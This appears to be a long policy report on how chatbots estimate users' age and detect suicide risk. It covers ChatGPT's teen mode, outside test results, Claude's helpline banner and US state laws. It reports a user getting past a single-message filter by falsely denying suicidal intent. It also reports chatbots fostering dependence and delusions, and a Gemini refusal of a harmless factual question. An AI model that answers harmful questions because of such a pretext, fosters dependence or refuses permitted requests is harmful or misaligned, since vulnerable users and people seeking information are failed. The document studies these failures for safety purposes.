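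In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Meta has also announced parental alerts for its AI.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares banning teenagers from AI until adulthood to telling an earlier generation to stay off the internet until 18. OpenAI reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. This figure is a good reason not to exclude them lightly, but it is little evidence of their safety, because a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it.

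Mistakes about age also have different consequences under the two policies. An adult whom OpenAI takes for a teenager gets a more restricted chatbot, while one whom Anthropic wrongly confirmed as a minor would lose access to Claude. Excluding minors gives teenagers a strong reason to hide their age. It could also cut off a 16-year-old during a bad week because she mentioned school, unless the company makes sure she has other support.

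### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026 for users aged 13 to 17, and expected to finish the global rollout within two weeks, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for an account within the ordinary app. The teen version limits sensitive content and is supposed to avoid romantic language, discourage emotional dependence and never imply that ChatGPT has feelings. It also has break reminders and study tools.

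OpenAI decides which accounts get it as follows.

1. ChatGPT asks for the user's age at sign-up. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes into the teen version.
2. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, including accounts whose owners have given an adult date of birth. It considers the general topics the person discusses, the times of day they are active, their patterns of use, how long the account has existed and their stated age.
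3. If the model is unsure or lacks information, OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience.
4. When the estimate points to a minor, OpenAI moves the account into the teen version and sends an email and a prompt to verify the user's age. The account stays active. Because estimates change over time, this can happen to someone who has long used the adult version.
5. An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside verification company, with a live selfie or a government ID, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

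Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Users who don't want to submit a selfie or ID can keep using the teen version.

The signals used to estimate age are plausible but ambiguous. A teacher preparing lessons for 13-year-olds will discuss much the same topics as her pupils, and so will a father helping with homework. New accounts are even harder to classify because there is little evidence beyond the stated age.

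The third step also offers limited protection because age prediction is slow. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Axios it can take up to two weeks. In the meantime, users get some added content protections, but weaker ones than in the teen version. A teenager who claims to be 19 could therefore go through an entire crisis before the system predicted their age.

### How often is the estimate wrong?

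The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults while the company was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. This is the only widely reported error rate. It may have changed since, as Engadget's summary says the rate applied at "one point" and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* says "at times". OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof. The company postponed adult mode indefinitely in early March 2026.

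If the 12% error rate applied evenly to 100 million weekly users under 18, the system would misclassify 12 million of them as adults. This assumes that the model alone decides, but teenagers who give their real age go into the teen version whatever the model predicts. If half of them did so, and the error rate among the rest were still 12%, the number would fall to six million. But the rate may be higher among teenagers who lie about their age, since some of them also try to sound older.

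Adults complain of the opposite mistake, being taken for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who were put in teen mode, and suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage topics may be the cause. Some subscribers objected more to having to send a selfie to lift the restrictions than to the restrictions themselves. The article gives no rate for these errors. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute noted that OpenAI had published no safety data for individual features, so outsiders have no official rate for either kind of error.

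The missing figure, the share of adults mistaken for minors, matters because adults far outnumber minors. With 900 million adult users, each percentage point of error puts nine million adults in the teen version. Suppose the model caught 88% of 100 million minors but also flagged 10% of adults. It would flag 88 million minors and 90 million adults, so more than half of the flagged users would be adults. OpenAI could reduce the 12% of minors it misses by flagging more doubtful accounts, but it would then misplace more adults.

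### A 13-year-old on an adult account

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published the most detailed outside test of these rules on October 7, 2026. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens (July 13 to August 17) and half after it (August 25 to September 28). Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News, but the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safer.

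To test age prediction, the institute used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 new chats, during and after school hours. They talked about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies sometimes gave the user's age as 13, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version and none of the testers had to verify their age.

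OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals and may need two weeks. The test lasted only one, so it does not prove that the accounts would never have switched. A single remark about age is reasonable to distrust, because adults write fiction, make jokes and let their children type. But the testers supplied a week of consistent evidence, and OpenAI's stated policy is to choose the safer version when in doubt. Under Anthropic's policy, a single such statement is enough to start a review.

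A mother who sees ChatGPT address her son as a 13-year-old would reasonably assume that the teen protections were on, even if his account did not have them. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* makes a harsher complaint about online services in general, that they can often identify children but claim otherwise and do nothing. This only partly applies to OpenAI, which does act on its age estimates. The institute wants OpenAI to treat every user as a minor until verified as an adult. That would prevent the mismatch between reply and account, but it would require age checks for hundreds of millions of people.

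### Alerts that did not arrive

Some of the institute's tests began with the correct age on the account. In the parental alert test, testers linked each new account to a parent's before the first message and divided the accounts among four invented teenagers. Amara, 14, was suicidal, Priya, 13, was harming herself, and Vivian and 16-year-old Elise had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and included explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, but no parent in the test received an alert.

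Alerts worked only slightly better on accounts with a longer history. Before the launch, the institute ran 990 prompts over several weeks on an account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. Two alerts arrived, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after. On a similar account after the launch, 251 of 450 prompts warranted a resource, and two alerts came within an hour of testing on the relevant topics. Neither alert included the time of the conversation, and no more came when the testers continued.

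OpenAI objects that the parent and teen accounts had not finished linking, which takes several hours. In a statement quoted in an Associated Press story on ABC News, the company said that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls became active. The institute replied that some accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI specified, but others for longer. Its head, Tom Siegel, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts were past the activation period and still produced no alerts.

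This dispute weakens the institute's theory that alerts depend on an account's history. The accounts that produced alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they had also been linked for weeks, so the linking delay could explain part of the difference. The accounts linked for more than three hours are better evidence, but the institute did not say how many there were. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a worried parent who links the accounts in the evening may get no alert about that night's conversations. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages only after it reviewed a draft of the assessment.

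A company that alerts a parent also assumes that the parent will help. That may be true in Vivian's case, but alerting Amara's father could have made things worse. A company can use an age rule to identify users who probably have a parent, but not to learn what that parent is like.

### Missed referrals

The institute also tested whether ChatGPT directed teenagers in trouble to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts and decided that 201 warranted a crisis resource. Testers then ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the launch. The table gives the share of replies to those 201 prompts that included each kind of help.

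| Help offered in the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT offered none of the first three kinds of help in 26% of cases, so the institute found that it missed more than one in four warranted referrals. Only 6% of all replies failed to mention a trusted adult, so at least 20% gave no crisis resource but did urge the teenager to tell someone. That advice may be enough for a teenager with a kind aunt but much less useful to one like Amara.

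The fall from 77% to 74% is too small to attribute to the teen version. It amounts to about six prompts in 201, and chatbots often answer the same prompt differently. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. It did not measure how often its raters agreed.

The changes were larger for particular conditions. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 64% to 32% for psychosis. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share with any resource stayed at 88%, below the institute's 95% standard. Replies about substance use improved, with hotline mentions rising from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which warranted one according to the psychiatrists. An age rule can't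 correct this kind of error, because every account in the test was already in the right age group.

ChatGPT also asked questions far less often after the launch. Before it, almost every reply to a prompt that warranted a referral contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. Without such questions, it is harder to tell a passing dark thought from an emergency.

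OpenAI disputes the referral findings too. According to Fried, it says its larger-scale data shows that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to under-18 users during the same period. Both results could be correct, because the number of displays can rise when more teenagers use ChatGPT or when it shows hotlines to more people who don't need them, as with the ADHD prompts. To answer the institute, OpenAI would have to publish the share of cases warranting a hotline in which ChatGPT displayed one.

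### One version for every teenager

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play prompt in testing, and it generally did not give harmful instructions about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The institute's clinical reviewers judged that much of what it told teenagers in crisis was sound. But a teenager could easily get out of the study hours a parent had set by deleting a prefix from a message. OpenAI told Axios that this flexibility was intentional. Testers also saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts.

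The teen version also treated all teenagers alike. Testers compared accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics. The institute made the same criticism of Gemini. If younger teenagers are more inclined to trust a chatbot, a single category for ages 13 to 17 loses some of the information that makes age useful. On a matched set of mental-health prompts, the reading level of replies also rose after the launch, from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, well above what many 13-year-olds read comfortably.

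An age rule could have helped most with emotional attachment, but the launch changed little there. The institute ran 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up on accounts for both ages, before and after August 18, and most of the replies were functionally identical. When a tester wrote that friends thought the user talked to ChatGPT too much, the reply in both rounds included "You don't have to stop talking to me." Under OpenAI's rules for teenagers, the model should not encourage emotional dependence. OpenAI can apply these rules without identifying which teenagers are in crisis, but it has to get the model to follow them.

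## How do chatbots infer risk from behaviour?

An age rule can put a 14-year-old into the teen version of a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether she is currently in crisis. A company has to infer that from what she writes and how she uses the product.

### From a message to an action

When the woman with the cover letter tells the chatbot that she wishes she were dead, a typical detection system handles her message in four steps.

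1. **Input.** The system passes her message to a model, often with some of the conversation that came before it.
2. **Score.** The model returns a label, such as "possible suicidal ideation", or a number. Suppose hers is 62 out of 100.
3. **Threshold.** The system compares that number with one the company chose in advance. At a threshold of 50 her message counts as a sign of risk, and at 70 it doesn't.
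4. **Action.** If the score is high enough, the system shows a helpline number, moves the conversation to another model or does whatever else the company has decided on.

Context can change the score a great deal. Without the forty minutes of conversation before it, her remark could be a song lyric or a joke about job applications. Unless someone has checked the score against real cases, 62 need not mean a 62% chance that she is suicidal.

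A company can run the same steps on the chatbot's replies. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), classifiers automatically block ChatGPT replies that violate the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. OpenAI admitted that some content had not been blocked when it should have been, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

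### Why companies use a separate classifier

The chatbot also judges risk because it has to decide how to answer. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise distress and encourage people to seek human support, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct anyone who expresses suicidal intent to professional help. This judgement need not produce a score and may be visible only in the reply. A separate detection system triggers Claude's helpline banner, according to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*.

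Unlike a classifier, a chatbot can ask what the user meant, but its own earlier replies can lead it into mistakes. Anthropic tested this with real conversations in which users had expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental-health struggles. Older Claude models had handled some of them badly, and newer models had to continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

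A separate classifier has no earlier replies to stay consistent with. It can be a small model, so running it on every conversation takes little compute, and the company can change the classifier's threshold without retraining the chatbot.

OpenAI describes its overlapping safeguards as defence in depth. If a classifier and a chatbot each missed 10% of cases, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 1% of cases. The real figure would probably be higher, because both work from the same text, and a remark too indirect for one to detect may well be missed by the other.

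### Five units of analysis

A chatbot could infer risk from a single message, a conversation, several sessions or the whole account. Saltz and Leibowicz add a fifth option, signals from outside the product. Each would give a different picture of the woman with the cover letter.

| Unit | What it might reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | She wishes she were dead | What led up to the remark |
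| Conversation | Her mood sinks as she discusses her old job | Similar remarks last week |
| Several sessions | Dark remarks on three evenings in a fortnight | Anything she wrote on another service |
| Account | Her stated age and how long she has used the chatbot | A crisis that began tonight |
| Outside signals | A report from her worried brother | Her distress, if nobody knows about it |

All the companies that Saltz and Leibowicz discuss in their primer have at least some filter for single messages. These filters are easy to get around. The primer cites an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was suicidal when he got a chatbot to answer a dangerous question by saying he wasn't suicidal and giving an innocent reason for asking.

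Looking at a whole conversation should help, but only if the system connects its parts. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with mental-health conversations teenagers might have. Saltz and Leibowicz report that the chatbots had become better at answering explicit statements but often missed "breadcrumbs", the scattered signs that together point to an emergency.

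OpenAI later trained ChatGPT to connect such signs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

The same update lets ChatGPT carry a warning from one conversation to another. A model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier remarks that may matter in a rare, high-risk case. ChatGPT is supposed to use them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In tests that spanned several conversations, the rate of safe replies about suicide and self-harm rose by 39%, though OpenAI again gives no starting rate. Testers showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

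In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score is a concern because an error in a summary could affect every sensitive conversation until the summary expires. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions no way for users to read or correct a summary.

Risk signals from outside the conversation depend on someone reporting them. Anthropic has a separate procedure for reports from users and third parties, in which it assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk is. A brother who has just spoken to the user by phone may know far more than any classifier can detect. But isolated users, who may need attention most, are the least likely to have someone who would report a concern.

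### How long should a warning last?

A system that follows someone over time needs a rule for combining old evidence with new. One simple option is a running score, which adds each day's evidence to a fraction of the previous day's total:

$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + x_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the score on day $t$, $x_t$ is the evidence from that day's messages, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the previous day's score that carries over, between 0 and 1. The score's half-life is the time it takes to halve when no new evidence arrives. It is one day if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and one week if $\lambda$ is about 0.906.

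An invented example shows how much the half-life matters. Suppose the threshold is 20 points, an alarming message adds 80, and a mild remark about being a burden adds 2.

| Half-life | How long one alarming message keeps the score at 20 or more | When one mild remark a day brings the score to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 days | Never |
| 7 days | 14 days | Day 29 |
| 30 days | 60 days | Day 12 |

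With a half-life of one day, the daily remarks never add up to more than 4 points, so the system would miss a slow decline. With a half-life of 30 days, it would take less than two weeks to flag someone who grumbles every evening, and it would treat a person as at risk for two months after a single terrible night.

The half-life should depend on the kind of evidence. A past suicide attempt should count for months, as it does for many users of the Columbia scale, while a dark remark after a bad interview should fade much sooner. A company could keep separate scores, with a long half-life for past behaviour and a short one for mood. For the woman with the cover letter, even the short half-life should last well beyond her brother's call.

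If someone stops writing, $x_t$ is zero and any score of this kind falls as if they were recovering, when they may be getting worse. Reassurance is not much more reliable, because people sometimes say they are fine just to end the questions. Both are reasons to let the score decay slowly, but that also means keeping sensitive information for longer. OpenAI consulted mental-health experts on how long ChatGPT should take earlier context into account, but in its announcement it says only that it keeps the summaries "for a limited time".

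### Claude's helpline banner

Anthropic designed the classifier behind Claude's banner to respond when a user may be in danger, when a user wants to help someone else in distress, or when a conversation involves fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. The classifier therefore detects a topic as well as people at risk, and the same banner can appear in all three cases.

ThroughLine, whose directory covers more than 170 countries, supplies the banner's helplines for the user's location. The banner may also offer a tool from the nonprofit Koko for writing a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through a crisis. Anthropic does not send conversations to either organisation. Users can dismiss the banner, and ignoring the resources does not affect their account.

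Anthropic would rather show a banner offering help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. This is sensible for a banner, but it makes the number of banners shown a poor measure of how many users are at risk. Broad detection does more harm when the system responds by refusing to answer. In a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, summarised by Saltz and Leibowicz, Gemini would not directly answer even a factual question about how many Americans die by suicide each year.

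After the banner appears, it is not shown again for about two hours. This pause is meant to avoid annoying the user and does not depend on whether their risk has fallen. If someone triggers the banner by discussing a bleak novel at nine o'clock, then mentions their own suicidal thoughts at ten, they would apparently not get a second banner, though Claude could still suggest a helpline in its reply.

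### How Claude replies

In late 2025 Anthropic tested Claude's replies to single messages of three kinds: requests that clearly signalled risk, harmless ones such as questions about suicide-prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of the clear-risk requests and refused 0.075% of the harmless ones. Anthropic published no separate figure for the ambiguous requests, which are the hardest to judge.

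The company's 2026 system cards, which report its tests of new models, don't give one either. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic compares models with and without Claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. The table gives the share of safe replies to single messages that posed a potential risk of suicide or self-harm, and the share of longer conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

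| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Single messages, Claude.ai | Conversations, no system prompt | Conversations, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Opus 5 | 99.3% | 100% | 69% | 90% |
| Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 63% | 90% |
| Fable 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 58% | 100% |

Refusals of harmless requests were rare, at no more than 0.15% without the system prompt and about 0.45% with it.

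The models did much worse in long conversations when they had no system prompt. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5, Anthropic had already acknowledged some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm, which it largely addressed by changing Claude.ai's instructions. The change protects Claude.ai users, but other companies that build products on the same models write their own instructions. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

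The conversation scores have margins of error of up to 14 percentage points, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models. Anthropic also revises its tests between releases, so the scores can't show whether Claude has got worse since 2025, when Opus 4.5 scored 86% without a system prompt. The users were simulated too. Anthropic's experts specified a character and its aims, and another Claude model wrote the messages.

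Expert reviewers at the company found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask directly about suicidal thoughts and to distinguish them from urges towards non-suicidal self-injury. Its replies also sometimes implied that self-harm was a workable way to cope, or reinforced a user's fears about seeking help. Changes to the system prompt only partly fixed these problems. None of these tests measures how often the banner's classifier detects a user at risk.

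### How ChatGPT routes conversations and alerts people

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. OpenAI said its reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By late October, OpenAI was also moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A user flagged by mistake gets a reply from a model they didn't choose, which is annoying but seldom serious.

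Other companies interrupt the conversation. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) says that its chatbot, Pi, refers users to crisis resources and may also pause the chat so that they take a break. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that ending a conversation and displaying a phone number may not be adequate support and could leave someone feeling abandoned.

OpenAI handles threats to others differently from self-harm. In August 2025, it said that a small team of human reviewers read conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI might refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support.

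When a chat raises concern about self-harm, OpenAI may alert someone the user knows. It can alert linked parents, though these alerts often failed to arrive in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. Since May 2026, adult users can also name a Trusted Contact, who has a week to accept the invitation. OpenAI aims to complete its human review in under an hour. It tells the contact in general terms that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, without quoting the chat. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time.

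The scheme doesn't help users who haven't heard of it. When a journalist and a colleague tested it for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user during sign-up. When she asked about it in voice mode, where the feature isn't available, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature when someone types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress, and reported "good adoption" without giving numbers.

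Experts were divided on how much the feature would help. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside had run focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, and they wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, pointed out that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden to others. They may therefore be reluctant to name anyone, so the people who sign up may not be those who most need an alert.

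### Night-time use, long sessions, attachment and delusion

Many people in trouble never say so explicitly, so companies have a reason to look at less direct signs. Some of these are closely tied to harm, while others may reflect only heavy use of the chatbot.

**Night-time use** is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI uses the time of day to help estimate a user's age, but does not list it among the warning signs in its accounts of how ChatGPT recognises distress. Someone writing at 3 a.m. may be kept awake by depression, or may be a nurse on a night shift. A change from someone's usual hours would be more informative, though a new baby could also cause one. The hour is more useful when considered alongside what the user says. In OpenAI's example, someone who has not slept for two nights excitedly says that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The danger is obvious from the words,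 and the lack of sleep helps explain them.

**Long sessions** carry a risk that depends little on who the user is. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. By October, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. These findings about ChatGPT's replies give a company good reason to check long conversations more carefully, but they don't show that people who have them are more vulnerable, since someone may spend hours debugging a spreadsheet.

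**Exclusive attachment** is closer to harm, because OpenAI's taxonomy defines it by damage to the rest of the user's life and not just hours of use. But since harm is part of the definition, flagging people who meet it doesn't show that attachment caused their problems. A lonely person may become attached to a chatbot because their friendships had already ended. The harm is also hard to observe. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. That user might have stopped seeing friends, or might just have had a dull lunch with family.

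**Signs of delusion** are the strongest of the four signs because they can be symptoms of illness, not just habits of use. In another of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. A chatbot can worsen such a user's distress by agreeing. A 2025 study by Moore and colleagues, which Saltz and Leibowicz summarise, found that language models encouraged delusional thinking in therapy-like settings. The primer also warns that a chatbot's memory can help sustain a delusion from one conversation to the next.

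A classifier has to separate delusion from fiction, role-play and unusual but harmless beliefs. OpenAI said in August 2025 that if a user claimed to be able to drive around the clock after two nights without sleep, ChatGPT might take the claim for play and respond with curiosity, which could subtly reinforce it. Asking about sleep and whether the person plans to drive would be a better way to judge the risk than looking at the length of the session or the time of day.

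## Whom does the law require chatbots to protect?

Companies have set most of these triggers and thresholds themselves, but American states have begun to write some into law after lawsuits over self-harm and suicide among minors who had used chatbots. Nearly a dozen states now require operators of "companion" chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, according to Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data policy.

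The chatbot laws of New York, California, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut all impose duties on companies towards anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts, and all except New York's add protections for minors. None contains a general definition of a vulnerable user. A diagnosis, a bereavement or a past suicide attempt does not by itself entitle a user to extra protection.

### Which chatbots count as companions?

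The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Washington's definition is similar. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, also from FPF, that such definitions may include general assistants even if companionship is not their main purpose.

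New York and Oregon define companions more narrowly, as systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. New York also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, according to AGORA's archived online copy of the law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). Connecticut's definition is broad, like Washington's, but has more exemptions.

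The woman with the cover letter was using her chatbot for a productivity task. In California, that use would not exempt a general assistant that also talks to people about their lives. Oregon's law might not cover a chatbot that never asks unprompted questions about feelings, even if many suicidal users confide in it.

### What must a company detect?

| State | In force | What the company must detect | Standard for detection | Who can sue under the law |
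|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | "Reasonable efforts" | Attorney general |
| California | January 2026 | Suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | "Evidence-based methods" | Injured people |
| Washington | January 2027 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | "Reasonable methods" | Injured people and attorney general |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | "Evidence-based methods" | Injured people |
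| Connecticut | January 2027 | Clear signs of a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence | "Evidence-based methods" | Attorney general |

If the woman's chatbot counts as a companion, her remark that she wished she were dead would probably require a referral in the first four states, although none of their laws defines suicidal ideation. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) applies to expressions "clearly indicating a risk", and a company might decide that her remark alone isn't clear enough. This wording could lead to fewer unnecessary referrals, but it could also miss more people who speak indirectly.

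The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) is unusual in mentioning intent. It refers to "input from the user that consists of" ideation or intent. Hanson takes the mention of intent to mean that companies must analyse inferred signals. Some inference is unavoidable, because people can express an intention without stating it, but this wording does not seem to require a company to calculate a risk score from night-time use or long sessions.

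Washington extends the detection requirement to eating disorders. Gluck expects companies to have trouble separating harmful language from ordinary talk about health. A question about the calories in a sandwich could come from someone with anorexia or someone with diabetes.

### Referrals, repeat warnings and lawsuits

All five states require companies to refer the user to crisis services. Oregon specifies the national 988 lifeline, but lets companies offer users they identify as under 25 a youth peer-support line instead. All except New York also require measures against chatbot output that encourages suicide or self-harm.

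Oregon and Connecticut require further action if the user expresses such thoughts again after a referral. In Oregon, the company must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what additional intervention the chatbot provides. Connecticut requires a referral to mental health services consistent with the same standard. Neither state defines these practices.

In California and Oregon, an injured person can seek a court order and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Oregon's law gives the attorney general no enforcement role, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's new AI companion law*. Washington treats violations as unfair or deceptive practices under its Consumer Protection Act, which also allows private suits. In New York, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

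Private lawsuits could encourage companies to flag too many users. A user whom the system missed may have a serious claim, while an unnecessary helpline banner hardly injures anyone, so a company worried about being sued would lower its threshold for flagging.

### When does a company know that a user is a minor?

California's extra protections apply only if the company knows that the user is a minor. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) protects known minors too, but also covers any companion "directed to minors", a phrase it does not define. Oregon's and Connecticut's protections apply if the company has reason to believe the user is under 18.

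Under this last standard, Gluck expects that companies will have to act on behavioural and contextual cues. A company that estimates users' ages for its own purposes could find it hard to ignore those estimates. If a companion's replies describe a user as 13 while the account remains in the adult version, as ChatGPT's did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, a court could reasonably ask why the company did not act. California's standard gives companies less reason to look for such evidence. FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that what a Californian company "knows" may depend on the information it collects and on a separate state law about age assurance.

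The protections also differ. California requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and restricts sexual content. Washington requires hourly reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and bans techniques such as excessive praise or simulated distress when a child wants to leave. Oregon and Connecticut have similar bans, and Connecticut adds tools for parents to manage screen time.

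New York's legislature went further in June 2026, passing a second bill and sending it to Governor Kathy Hochul. The bill would bar companion chatbots from using certain features with anyone under 18, such as flattery or claims to have a relationship with the user, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

### What counts as "evidence-based"?

California, Oregon and Connecticut require evidence-based methods but don't specify what evidence is sufficient. A company could cite the Columbia scale or a classifier whose labels match those of psychiatrists. Either could arguably be called evidence-based but might not work well in a chatbot. The laws set no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so a company could argue that a well-studied classifier qualifies even if it misses half the people it should detect.

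Hanson objects that, outside clinical settings, no scalable and highly accurate method exists for predicting an individual's intent to self-harm. One approach she considers is ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer brief surveys throughout the day. The approach depends on people continuing to respond, and researchers disagree about which signals best predict risk.

Her objection is stronger against predicting what a user will do later than against recognising a suicidal statement, which is what the laws mainly require. Recognition is easier, but it is still hard when the statement is indirect. In one test that Hanson describes, a chatbot treated a passive remark about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

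The laws also don't specify when a chatbot must end a conversation, which Hanson says adds to companies' uncertainty. Legislators were probably right not to set a fixed cutoff, since ending the chat can do harm. A rule on what a company must do after a referral fails would be more useful. Oregon requires "additional intervention" at that point, but a company could interpret this as anything from a follow-up question to a call from a trained counsellor.

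### What does a referral count measure?

From July 2027, companies must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from these reports. Oregon and Washington require companies to publish their counts themselves, while New York and Connecticut don't require a count.

Hanson argues that missed cases will make it hard for companies to produce accurate reports. A company can still count its referrals accurately, but that count is a poor measure of how many users were at risk or how many the system missed.

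For example, when the company in the opening hypothetical raised its classifier's threshold, the number of flagged users fell from 135 to 44, but the number of at-risk users the classifier missed rose from 10 to 25. If each flagged user received one referral, a regulator who saw only the referral counts might think users had become safer.

Even a large change in actual risk may have little effect on the number of referrals. When the number of people at risk fell by 80%, from 50 to 10, the same classifier still flagged 107 users at its original threshold, so referrals would fall by only about 21%.

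The counts also depend on product design, because California counts notifications rather than people. Claude's banner doesn't reappear for about two hours after it is shown, so a user who is distressed all evening might receive two or three. Another chatbot could show a helpline after every worrying message and record 20 notifications for the same user. Banners prompted by fiction may not belong in the count, but a company that uses the same system for fiction and real distress may have trouble separating them.

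Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* says it's unclear whether companies must count referrals made before the law took effect. A similar question arises for Oregon's first reports, due by the end of 2027, because they cover the preceding calendar year.

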